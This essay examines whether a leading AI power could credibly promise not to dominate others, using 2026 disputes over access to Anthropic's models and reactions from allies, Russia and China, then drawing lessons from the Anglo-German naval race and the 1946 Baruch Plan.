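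The full remark resembles the plans for a benevolent lead. Putin assumed that the leader in AI could dominate, and promised that Russia would be generous if it led. He attached no conditions, whereas Amodei's coalition would ask for political support. But Putin offered no way to hold Russia to the promise, which was easy to make because Russia was not ahead. The remark also suggests that he gives the idea of a decisive advantage more weight than it receives in Chinese policy documents, although one sentence to schoolchildren is weak evidence of what the Russian state believes.

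Putin returned to the subject at a Moscow AI conference in November 2023. According to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*, he said the West should not be allowed to develop a monopoly and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy.

Three years later he presented Russia as an alternative supplier. At a business summit in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026, he accused "former hegemons" of trying to contain countries that are making progress, according to *Putin's Key Statements at the APEC Business Summit* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Russian news site Nakanune quotes him saying that the old instruments of economic domination and coercion had largely lost their power to frighten, and that sanctions, for example, had failed to isolate Russia. The next day he offered to share Russian expertise in digital technology and AI with Asia-Pacific countries,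 with guarantees of their sovereignty and data safety, the Russian agency Prime reports. The business newspaper Vedomosti lists joint projects in energy and logistics alongside AI.

Some governments would find this more attractive than the entente, because Amodei's bargain asks them to support the spread of democracy and Putin's leaves their politics alone. But Russia may have little to share. Key4biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen*, an Italian account of the summit, points out that Russia lacks the industrial capacity of the United States or China across the AI supply chain, that sanctions limit its access to Western components, and that working with Beijing could make Moscow itself more dependent. Governments also have reason to doubt Putin's guarantee of sovereignty, since Russia invaded Ukraine.

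Putin was talking about sanctions and monopolies in general, so these speeches are only indirect evidence of how Moscow would treat an American offer to share AI. Russia's experience of sanctions is probably the best guide. The country has already lost access to Western technology because of a political decision, and a share in the coalition's AI would depend on the same governments.

### Eighteen days in June

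Allied governments learned from Washington's order to Anthropic that they could lose access to American AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 pm on 12 June and barred foreign users, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

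South Korea had been relying on one of them for its cyber defences. On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing software before attackers could exploit it, to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the new members included Samsung, the chipmaker SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the state-run Korea Internet & Security Agency. They lost access ten days later. These were allied organisations doing defensive work that Anthropic had approved, which is close to what Amodei's coalition would want its members to do.

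The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Applying that rule to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, was unprecedented. For eighteen days, a Korean agency repairing software needed a licence, as a Chinese intelligence unit would have.

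On 26 June the commerce secretary exempted certain "trusted partners" from the order on Mythos 5. Anthropic then said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the Commerce Department withdrew the whole directive on 30 June. American defenders therefore got the model back before allied ones did.

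Washington may not have been thinking about its allies when it issued the order. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", and described foreign customers as collateral damage. The government and Anthropic still disagree about what prompted it. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science advisory council, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards and that Amodei had refused to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

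If Fortune is right, someone could sincerely promise to share AI and still cut off the recipients because of a quarrel at home.

### Partners or dependants?

European politicians of very different views responded by calling for AI sovereignty, meaning AI that another state cannot switch off. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names among them Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and the right-wing leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune that the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies were "quite annoyed and upset". He thought the order began an era in which the United States would use AI as a weapon against its traditional allies.

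The European Commission's complaint was narrower. It accepted that Washington might have to restrict a dangerous model, but objected to the restriction applying to Europe. Its spokesman said that powerful models raise serious security concerns, but that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026).

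Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, was milder still. In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he said that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation" but that Canada would be wrong to accept it without building and diversifying.

All of them used the order to support plans they already had. The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* notes that eight days before the order, Carney had launched a $2.3 billion national AI strategy that treats dependence on foreign cloud companies as a vulnerability. The Commission had also already proposed its technology sovereignty package, and in 2025 South Korea had opened a state-backed contest to build national AI models. Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI* quotes Sung Kim, the head of the Korean company Upstage,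 as saying that countries controlling the basic technology can curtail access at any time. Kim had an interest in saying so, because Upstage was one of four finalists in the South Korean contest, which gives competitors computing resources.

Some remedies, such as using several AI models instead of one, would help less than they seem to. Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), a column in a Korean newspaper, recommends this but warns that South Korea must avoid depending on a single country as well as a single company. Suppose a Korean hospital has two suppliers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of cutting it off in a given year. The chance of losing both that year is 0.25 per cent. If both suppliers are American and one order from Washington would stop them both, the chance is about 5 per cent, so the second supplier adds almost no protection. On the day the commerce secretary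 exempted Anthropic's trusted partners, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and the government was given the partners' names. Mayer Brown's account of this suggests that the risks of losing different American suppliers are not independent.

Dong-A Ilbo's other recommendation is to become indispensable. The Netherlands has a seat in every major negotiation on chip controls because one Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. That gives the Dutch a say that does not depend on American goodwill. But it would last only until someone else could make the machines, and a state with AI good enough to speed up all research might learn how. Allies could then lose their bargaining power along with the rivals.

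Five days after the order, G7 leaders met 11 technology executives in Evian, France. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) describes the leaders uniting against a common adversary. Macron wanted better regulation to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes, and Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said that Europe and the United States had "a common responsibility to lead". Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British company Synthesia, spoke of the G7 and its allies winning the race.

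Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, was the main sceptic. He warned that whoever owns and enforces AI standards can become unassailable in other countries, and that American companies tend to ask others to trust standards set in the United States. Mistral competes with those companies, but his point applies to any coalition whose leader also writes its rules.

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) concludes that the other G7 members intend to pursue both independence from the United States and cooperation with it. These aims are compatible, because the members see themselves as America's partners when they think about China and as its dependants when they think about their own access. The entente could therefore expect their support against Beijing, but they would want a role in deciding who gets cut off, and Amodei's proposal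 does not describe one.

### The Gulf, India and Japan

Governments that Washington has courted with chips and data centres are similarly careful. In late June the United States announced that 35 countries had signed a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" connected with Pax Silica, its supply-chain coalition. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, dismissed digital sovereignty as "backward and counterproductive". In the same week Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*). He said it was too early to judge what the Anthropic order meant for that goal, and that the United States needed its technology deployed around the world to keep its own position.

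Sharaf was describing an exchange in which each side needs the other. If Trump carries out his November threat to keep American companies from building data centres abroad, the Emirates will still be able to buy AI, but another government will control the machines that run it.

India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration that month, but no member of the European Union did. The declaration, which Tulsa Today reproduces, calls "leadership in strategic, trusted technologies" critically important to national security without specifying whose leadership. An American official can therefore read it as support for an American lead, and an Indian official can read it as support for India's own industry. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, an Indian report, places the signing amid growing competition with China. Delhi's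 signature is weak evidence of anything beyond a wish for secure supplies and some distance from Beijing.

### Outside both camps

Most governments in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia belong to neither coalition and have no leading AI laboratory to protect. At the United Nations they have mostly avoided taking sides. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one led by the United States on safe and trustworthy systems and one led by China on helping developing countries build their own capacity. Such texts are easy to agree to, but the consensus does suggest that these governments want help from both powers and see no gain in choosing between them. The G7's arrangement excludes most of the developing world and gives these governments little voice. Bitter notes that it also excludes China, which leaves its claim to universal legitimacy unsettled.

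When they buy AI systems they do have to choose, and Chinese models have the advantage of being cheaper and often open-weight, which means that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for the whole world because it ran on machines that Anthropic controlled. A Chinese company ordered by Beijing to withdraw a model could not take it back from a ministry in Nairobi that had already downloaded it, though it could refuse to release the next one.

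Saif Khan, a former adviser to the American commerce secretary, told a panel that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin, Axios reported. Emily Weinstein, who works for the congressional commission that had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, was more worried that China also offers the underlying infrastructure cheaply or free. She argued that developing countries could end up relying on Chinese systems that do not work with American ones, which she called a "Huawei model on steroids", though her former department had just shown that American systems carry the same risk.

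Chen Liang, a professor of strategy in Singapore, doubts that other countries will remain free to choose among AI systems. In a commentary summarised by Singapore Management University, he argues that Washington and Beijing are both tightening control over AI and will probably require their own critical infrastructure, businesses and telecoms networks to use only domestic language models. Countries in between would then face two incompatible systems, and might lose access to one by using the other.

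### China's promises

China also claims to be harmless. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, affirms that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and opposes exclusive groups. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Both build on a much older pledge never to seek hegemony. Deng Xiaoping put it most strongly at the United Nations in 1974, when he said that if China ever became a superpower that bullied others, the people of the world should expose it, oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it.

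Deng's version at least includes a penalty. But other countries would have to impose it once China had become a superpower, when doing so would be hardest, and his successors have not offered anyone the means. The pledge has the same weakness as Amodei's bargain, since each would have to hold when its maker was strongest.

The newer proposals offer somewhat better terms, because they don't require political reform in return for help. It is less clear who would control them. An organisation based in Shanghai might give developing countries real votes, or it might let Beijing set the standards, as Mensch fears the Americans will. Key4biz points to an apparent contradiction between China's calls for an open system and its competition to control the most important technologies and supply chains. China's commitment to openness would be properly tested only if it were ahead.

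Washington has responded by organising supply chains that avoid China and warning others about dependence on it. Tokyo and Delhi, which both have territorial disputes with Beijing, have joined that effort. This does not prove that they think Chinese leaders are lying about hegemony, since a government that cannot tell may still prefer not to rely on their word.

Taiwan has the strongest reason to disregard China's pledge not to dominate other countries. Beijing regards the island as part of China, so in its view the pledge does not apply there. China could take control of Taiwan and its factories, which make most of the world's advanced chips, and still say it had never sought hegemony.

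## Why did Germany not accept that British naval supremacy was harmless?

Like China's leaders, British officials before the First World War said that others had nothing to fear from their country's strength. Britain had the most powerful navy in the world, and they thought other countries were better off for it. Germany disagreed, and from 1898 it built a battle fleet to challenge British supremacy. Both countries later published many of their secret papers, so historians can compare what the British claimed about their navy with what Germans wrote to one another about it.

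### The British case

Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the Foreign Office, observed in a confidential memorandum for his superiors, *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England* (1907), that a navy that commands the sea is in effect the neighbour of every country with a coast. He thought such a navy would naturally inspire "universal jealousy and fear", and that the rest of the world might combine to overthrow it. Britain could not survive that, because it had a small army and imported its food.

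Crowe explained that other countries put up with British supremacy because British policy suited them. Above all they wanted independence, and Britain had its own reasons to protect it, since a state that conquered its neighbours might grow strong enough to threaten Britain too. They also wanted to trade freely, and Britain kept its markets open. Every country would prefer to rule the sea itself, he wrote, but if it could not, it would rather Britain did than anyone else.

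Crowe's argument is better than a promise of good behaviour because it gives Britain a reason to keep behaving well. If British ministers abused their sea power, other states would unite against them. But Crowe offered no evidence that foreign governments saw things this way. His argument also required Britain to satisfy only a majority of countries, so a country outside that majority could face the world's strongest navy while the other states were content to let it.

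*British Documents on the Origins of the War 1898-1914* (Gooch and Temperley, 1928) contains the whole memorandum. Crowe considered two explanations of German policy: either Germany was deliberately aiming to dominate Europe and the seas, or it was a vigorous young power looking for trade and influence without any fixed plan. He saw a flaw in the first, because a government that secretly meant to destroy British power should have kept Britain in a good mood until it was ready, and Germany had spent twenty years annoying it. But he decided that London didn't have to choose between them, because unplanned growth could leave Germany just as dangerous as planned conquest.

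Crowe therefore judged Germany by what it might become able to do, but expected Germany to judge Britain by its interests and record. A German official who applied Crowe's test to the Royal Navy would have given little weight to British intentions.

Eyre Crowe did not want to stop Germany building ships. He thought that a country with Britain's fleets had no business dictating to others, and that trying would only make the Germans more determined. He wanted Britain to lay down two ships for every German one until Germany saw that the race was hopeless. He also wanted it to welcome German expansion wherever this did not harm British interests or those of countries to which Britain had treaty obligations, though the British government would decide where that was the case.

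### Sanderson's reply

Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, wrote a long reply to Crowe's memorandum in February 1907. He called Germany a tight bargainer and "a most disagreeable antagonist", but he thought Crowe had made a record of ordinary, often clumsy diplomacy look like a list of crimes.

One of Sanderson's examples shows what naval supremacy meant in practice. During the Boer War, the Royal Navy seized three large German mail ships at almost the same time, searched two of them thoroughly, and found nothing to justify the seizure. Sanderson believed that Britain would have called this intolerable if anyone had done it to British ships. Crowe replied in the margin that Britain had then waived its right of search as a friendly concession, and that German leaders had used the concession to stir up more hostility. Both men may have been right,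 because a concession that Britain could withdraw whenever it liked would have reminded German shipowners that Britain controlled the sea.

Sanderson also wrote that if taking territory was immoral in itself, Germany's sins since 1871 were light compared with Britain's. He thought that to a foreigner who read British newspapers, the empire must look like a giant with "gouty fingers and toes stretching in every direction", which screamed whenever anybody came near. He recommended consulting Germany early, bargaining with it, and leaving it places to expand. He thought it unreasonable to suppose Germany wanted a quarrel, though it might want a better chance of success if one came.

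Crowe rejected Sanderson's claim that Germany was not ungrateful for friendly support, writing that the British were "undoubtedly the most cordially detested of her neighbours". The comment is awkward for Crowe, who had just explained why the world preferred British supremacy to any other country's.

Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, called Crowe's memorandum most valuable and sent it to the prime minister and other senior ministers. On Sanderson's reply he noted, "It may all come to rest now." The Foreign Office did not print it for confidential circulation until September 1908. Crowe's paper may have had less effect on policy than its fame suggests. A history of Anglo-French relations on the Flamborough Manor website argues that writers have consistently overstated his influence, and that Grey controlled his officials by 1911 at the latest.

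### The Copenhagen complex

Germany's industry and foreign trade had grown quickly, and much of that trade went by sea. Vital supplies such as Swedish iron ore crossed the Baltic, and ships bound for the Atlantic had to pass the British Isles. Germany's small fleet could not protect its merchant ships or colonies against the Royal Navy.

Many Germans also feared that Britain would destroy their fleet before it grew large enough to matter. They had in mind Britain's attack on Denmark in 1807, during the Napoleonic Wars. A British army landed there in August, besieged Copenhagen, and bombarded the city for three nights until the Danes surrendered their fleet, as *A Prelude to the British Bombardment of Copenhagen* recounts. The British feared that the ships would fall into French hands.

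George Canning, the British foreign secretary, defended the attack on Copenhagen by citing secret intelligence from Tilsit, where the French and Russian emperors had met that summer. *The secret intelligence from Tilsit* finds that the letter he received contains too many mistakes to be worth much as a source, although the emperors may have discussed a league against Britain. Britain took Denmark's fleet because of a suspicion that may have been wrong. The German fear of a similar attack takes its name from Steinberg's *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966).

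Some British naval officers encouraged Germany's distrust. Dunley argues in *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908* (2015) that Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in October 1904, deliberately used the threat of attack to deter Germany from war. Fisher told a journalist that he had proposed to King Edward VII that they "have a picnic at Kiel", Germany's main Baltic naval base, and seize the German fleet. According to the journalist, the king thought him mad. In autumn 1904, newspapers close to Fisher openly discussed destroying the German fleet, though Dunley has only circumstantial evidence that Fisher was behind the articles.

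Dunley finds no evidence that the Admiralty studied such an attack and concludes that Fisher only meant to shock. But Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, told the prime minister that Fisher had been serious. If Fisher was bluffing, his own minister did not realise it, and officials in Berlin had little chance of doing so.

Private letters suggest that Germany's leaders really were afraid. On Christmas Eve 1904 the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the British ambassador that many Germans expected an attack. He may have been exaggerating, but the next day he wrote to a colleague that the Kaiser and the responsible military and naval authorities had believed it too. Fearing a British attack like the one on Copenhagen in 1807, the Kaiser had his staffs look for a way to resist. The only plan they could find was to seize neutral Denmark at the start of the war and block the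 straits into the Baltic.

The British found all this baffling. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the navy would strike first, before the enemy had time to read in the newspapers that war had begun. Few people in Britain thought the remark unusual. The Kaiser summoned the British ambassador, and Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, called the Germans "ludicrously sensitive". A month earlier the German ambassador in London had reported that the British "do not realise that we fear them".

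Fisher used the British fleet to frighten Germany, and Dunley considers this policy a success. During the Moroccan crisis of 1905 and 1906, the Kaiser backed down, partly because he thought his navy was not ready for war. But the policy worked only if Germans believed that British supremacy was dangerous to them, so Britain could not also expect them to see it as harmless.

### Tirpitz's risk theory

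Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral who planned the German fleet, aimed for two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). He thought this would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Even if Britain won, he reasoned, it would lose so many ships that a third power could then defeat it, so a British government that understood this would not attack.

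Suppose Britain has 60 battleships and Germany 40, and that Britain would lose 30 of its ships sinking the German fleet. If France and Russia are hostile and together have 35, Britain would lose command of the sea with its remaining 30, so it would do better to leave Germany alone. If France and Russia are friendly, the same battle would leave Britain supreme. Tirpitz's theory therefore depended on Britain having other enemies. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in between Japan sank most of the Russian battle fleet. As a result, by 1907 the German fleet deterred Britain much less than Tirpitz had planned.

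The theory also implied a dangerous period before the fleet reached full size, when it would be too weak to deter Britain but strong enough to worry it. A British government that expected trouble would do best to strike early. According to *Naval Route to the Abyss*, Seligmann and Nägler's collection of documents from both navies, Tirpitz hoped the fleet would be ready in the 1920s. Britain would therefore have two decades to consider the attack that Germans feared.

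Tirpitz wanted the fleet to deter an attack and, Bönker writes, to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world empire. British officials could not tell whether the fleet was meant for protection or coercion, since the same ships would serve for both. Tirpitz was asking Britain to believe that a growing fleet a few hundred miles from its coast was no threat. Britain found this as hard to believe as Germany found Crowe's argument that British naval supremacy was harmless.

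### The race

In 1889 Britain adopted the two-power standard, which required its battle fleet to at least equal the next two strongest fleets combined, at the time those of France and Russia. Tirpitz thought Germany needed a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's to be safe. If Germany had one, Britain could not meet its standard once any third navy had more than a third of Britain's strength, so Tirpitz's idea of safety was incompatible with Britain's.

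Germany's navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns and a top speed of more than 21 knots and made every existing battleship obsolete. Britain's large stock of older ships now counted for much less, so Germany had a chance to compete from a nearly level start. A German bill of 1908 raised the pace to four large ships a year.

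According to the History Learning Site, a reference site for schools, Germany added seven dreadnoughts in 1908 and 1909 while Britain added four, which left Britain with eight and Germany with seven. These totals exclude battle-cruisers, which were faster and had lighter armour, and of which Britain already had three. In the spring of 1909, British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building even faster. They had intended to order four dreadnoughts, and four more if necessary, but ordered all eight after a noisy campaign in the press and Parliament. Germany added only one in 1910.

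From 1910 to 1914 Britain added 21 dreadnoughts to Germany's 10, slightly more than the two for one that Crowe had recommended. Over the whole period the totals were 29 and 17. Tirpitz's ratio would have required 19 or 20 German ships, so he came fairly close, but Germany never reached the point at which Britain would stop building or make concessions.

In December 1911 The Spectator's *Topics of the Day* complained that relations were bad because Germany wanted Britain to abandon France and Britain refused. Two months later Lord Haldane, the war secretary, went to Berlin to seek an agreement. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality if others forced a war on Germany. The British would promise only not to attack Germany without provocation, because a neutrality pledge might leave France to fight alone while each side argued about who had started the war. The British also wanted Germany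 to slow its shipbuilding, which Tirpitz would not do without the pledge. While Haldane was in Berlin, Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, said in a speech that the British navy was a necessity and the German one in some ways a luxury. The talks failed, and Germany passed another navy law that spring.

Germans heard Churchill's argument as a British minister deciding what Germany needed. The argument had some merit, since Britain could starve without control of the sea, while Germany had Europe's strongest army to protect it.

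### Fear or ambition?

Historians disagree about why Germany built the fleet, and the answer affects whether Britain could have reassured Germany. Steinberg sees fear as a major cause. Volker Berghahn emphasises ambition and domestic politics, arguing that the fleet was meant to break British supremacy in the long run and rally Germans around the monarchy. Paul Kennedy concluded that Britain wanted to preserve the existing order, while Germany wanted to change it for both defensive and offensive reasons. Jan Rüger describes how both countries staged ship launches and fleet reviews partly for their own voters, which makes it harder to read every display as a message to the rival.

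Matthew Seligmann, in Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016), argues that the race was a real contest in which each country saw that the other could frustrate its aims. He also disputes the view that Britain's navy worried mainly about France and Russia until 1906. In *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906*, he shows that British intelligence thought poorly of both fleets, reporting that Russia's Black Sea ships were laid up for eight months of every year and that each new French minister undid his predecessor's plans. The Admiralty could therefore turn its attention to Germany earlier than other historians have thought. If he is right, Germans were correct that Britain's navy was concerned with them, even when they exaggerated the danger.

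Ambition was probably the original motive, since Germany passed its first two navy laws several years before Fisher took office and Tirpitz wanted more from the fleet than safety. But the letters and war plans of 1904 and 1905 are good evidence that German fear was real by then, and it probably helped to keep the programme going.

Britain might have eased German fears by disowning Fisher's talk, or by keeping its fleet out of the Baltic instead of sending it to cruise there in the summer of 1905. Neither step would have satisfied German ambition. Crowe himself described how German merchants found other nations "at home" overseas while Germany was "at best received but as an honoured guest". A promise of good treatment would still have left Germany a guest, so Germans who wanted equal standing would have refused it even if they believed it.

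The two motives are harder to separate than the debate suggests, though, because a country that merely wants to stop depending on a rival's goodwill has to build much the same fleet as one that wants to dominate. American officials today face the same difficulty in interpreting China's insistence on making its own chips.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

Crowe's case rested on other states being able to combine and defeat Britain. That gave Britain a reason to treat them well, whatever its ministers privately felt. A decisive AI advantage would remove this check, so its advocates cannot use Crowe's best argument and have to rely more on the holder's character and promises.

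British supremacy was also limited to the sea. The German diplomat Friedrich von Holstein joked that English ships have no wheels. Britain could blockade or humiliate Germany, but because of the German army it could not conquer the country without allies. Some of the AI plans envisage superiority on land, at sea and in cyberspace at once. However, China has nuclear weapons, unlike Germany at the time.

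Battleships took years to build, and anyone could count them when they were launched. Even so, the British panicked in 1909 about ships that Germany was not building. Governments will find it harder to measure a rival's progress in AI, because a model in a private data centre may improve within weeks and outsiders cannot inspect it. Admirals could also assume that a battleship would go where its captain ordered, whereas Tegmark and others doubt that anyone will control the most advanced AI systems.

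Britain also left Germany free to compete. It traded with Germany, and Crowe opposed any attempt to stop German shipbuilding. In this respect, the terms Germany rejected were more generous than those China now faces under American chip controls.

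## Why did the American offer of 1946 to internationalise the atom fail to reassure Moscow?

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to destroy them and hand control of the technology to an international body. Britain had left Germany free to build warships but never offered to give up its own. Amodei's entente would keep its lead, so in this respect the American terms were more generous. The Soviet Union didn't accept them, and in August 1949 it tested a bomb of its own.

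### An owner for the dangerous plants

The offer began with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. It soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

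The consultants thought that inspectors alone could not stop a country from making bombs, because power station fuel and bomb material are made by the same processes until a late stage. They wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every activity with a military use (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Countries could still do research and generate power with fuel from the Authority. Inspectors would not have to judge a plant's purpose, because any dangerous plant in national hands would break the rules. The consultants also hoped to "denature" the fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, but this later proved technically impossible.

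The American planners also considered what would happen if the arrangement collapsed. The Authority would spread its reactors and factories among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be left without any if the others went back to making weapons. Proposals for joint AI projects sometimes revive this idea, which gives a rival more than a promise to rely on. But plants on Soviet soil would also have made it easier for the Soviet Union to break the agreement. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American offer to the United Nations, estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants.

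### Baruch's terms

Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed their plan. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he kept the Authority but left more of the industry in private hands. He also called for swift and certain punishment of violators, and asked the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over it. Zaidi and Dafoe think punishment could have meant atomic attack, which only the United States could have carried out because no other country had atomic bombs.

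Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once countries had agreed on a system of control and put it "into effective operation". He set no date and made the promise subject to American constitutional processes, which gave the Senate a say. He justified the delay by arguing that a country about to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". A Soviet official could have made the same argument and asked what Moscow would receive, beyond words, before it let foreigners survey its uranium.

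The veto became the most public dispute, though it probably mattered less than Baruch thought. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch stressed the veto issue so heavily to the American public that he left himself little room to compromise.

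### Gromyko reverses the order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty banning atomic weapons. Countries would destroy all their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, then set up committees under the Security Council, with the veto intact. The draft included no inspections, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, which quotes Truman refusing to "throw away our gun" until he was sure the rest of the world could not arm against the United States.

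Under the Soviet proposal, governments would punish violators within their own borders. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* records that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. Gromyko later said that critics had misunderstood him and that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any against itself.

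The two plans aimed at roughly the same outcome, no national bombs and some kind of control, but they differed in who would be exposed if the process broke down halfway. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and admit foreigners to its plants while the Americans still had bombs. If Washington then walked away, it would have kept its weapons and had a good idea of which Soviet sites to bomb. Wallace told Truman that the Russians had only "two cards", American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs and then trust that nobody was building any in a closed country.

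Suppose going first brings a country a gain *G* if the agreement holds and a loss *L* if the other side abandons it, and the country puts the chance of abandonment at *q*. Going first is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*) × *G* is greater than *q* × *L*. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, *q* must be below a fifth. Two governments could therefore both want the final agreement and still refuse to go first. In 1946, few people in Washington or Moscow would have put *q* that low.

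Smaller alternating steps would have reduced *L*, but the United States still had fewer than 20 bombs to divide among them in 1947, and it wanted to keep that number secret. Knowledge also could not be taken back once shared, whether it was the location of a Soviet reactor that American bomber crews had learned or a bomb design that the Russians had learned.

Under Baruch's terms of 5 December, which Gromyko (1946) sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, the Commission would also decide when each step was complete. It had 12 members, and the Soviet Union could normally count on the support of only one of them, Poland. The Americans and their friends would therefore have judged whether the conditions for American disarmament had been met.

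### The vote of December 1946

The Soviet position softened that autumn. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow in October that it was on the defensive because it seemed to oppose all verification. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council.

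Baruch pressed for a vote anyway. On 20 December the Commission approved his plan in principle by 10 votes to none, with Poland abstaining and Gromyko withdrawing from the discussion (*Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved*, The Harvard Crimson, 1946). In the decisive vote on 30 December, ten members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority but insisted on a veto over punishment, according to *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946).

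Truman called the Commission's vote of ten to none "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative* (Truman, 1947). But the Commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. The vote probably did more to confirm Soviet fears than to calm them. Skobeltsyn had already written that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American. In a record held by the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet delegates later described the plan as an international trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable majority. The vote was good evidence for that description, even if the ten members who voted for the plan thought it was fair.

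### Terms, tests or Stalin?

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The plan's terms therefore cannot explain why he wanted one, and historians doubt that he would have agreed to any form of international control. According to the Wilson Center article, his concessions on inspection were an attempt to deny the United States a political victory.

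Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The recollection is late, and Gromyko had reason to make his government's refusal sound realistic. If it is accurate, though, the Soviet bomb programme was partly a result of disbelief in American promises, so Stalin's determination to have a bomb and his distrust of the American offer are compatible explanations for the refusal.

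Moscow had some reason to doubt the offer. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants behind the Acheson-Lilienthal report sincerely thought their plan could work. But Baruch's team would accept only a deal that required the United States to give up nothing substantial, and by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Moscow could not know which of these groups would be in charge when the United States was due to destroy its bombs.

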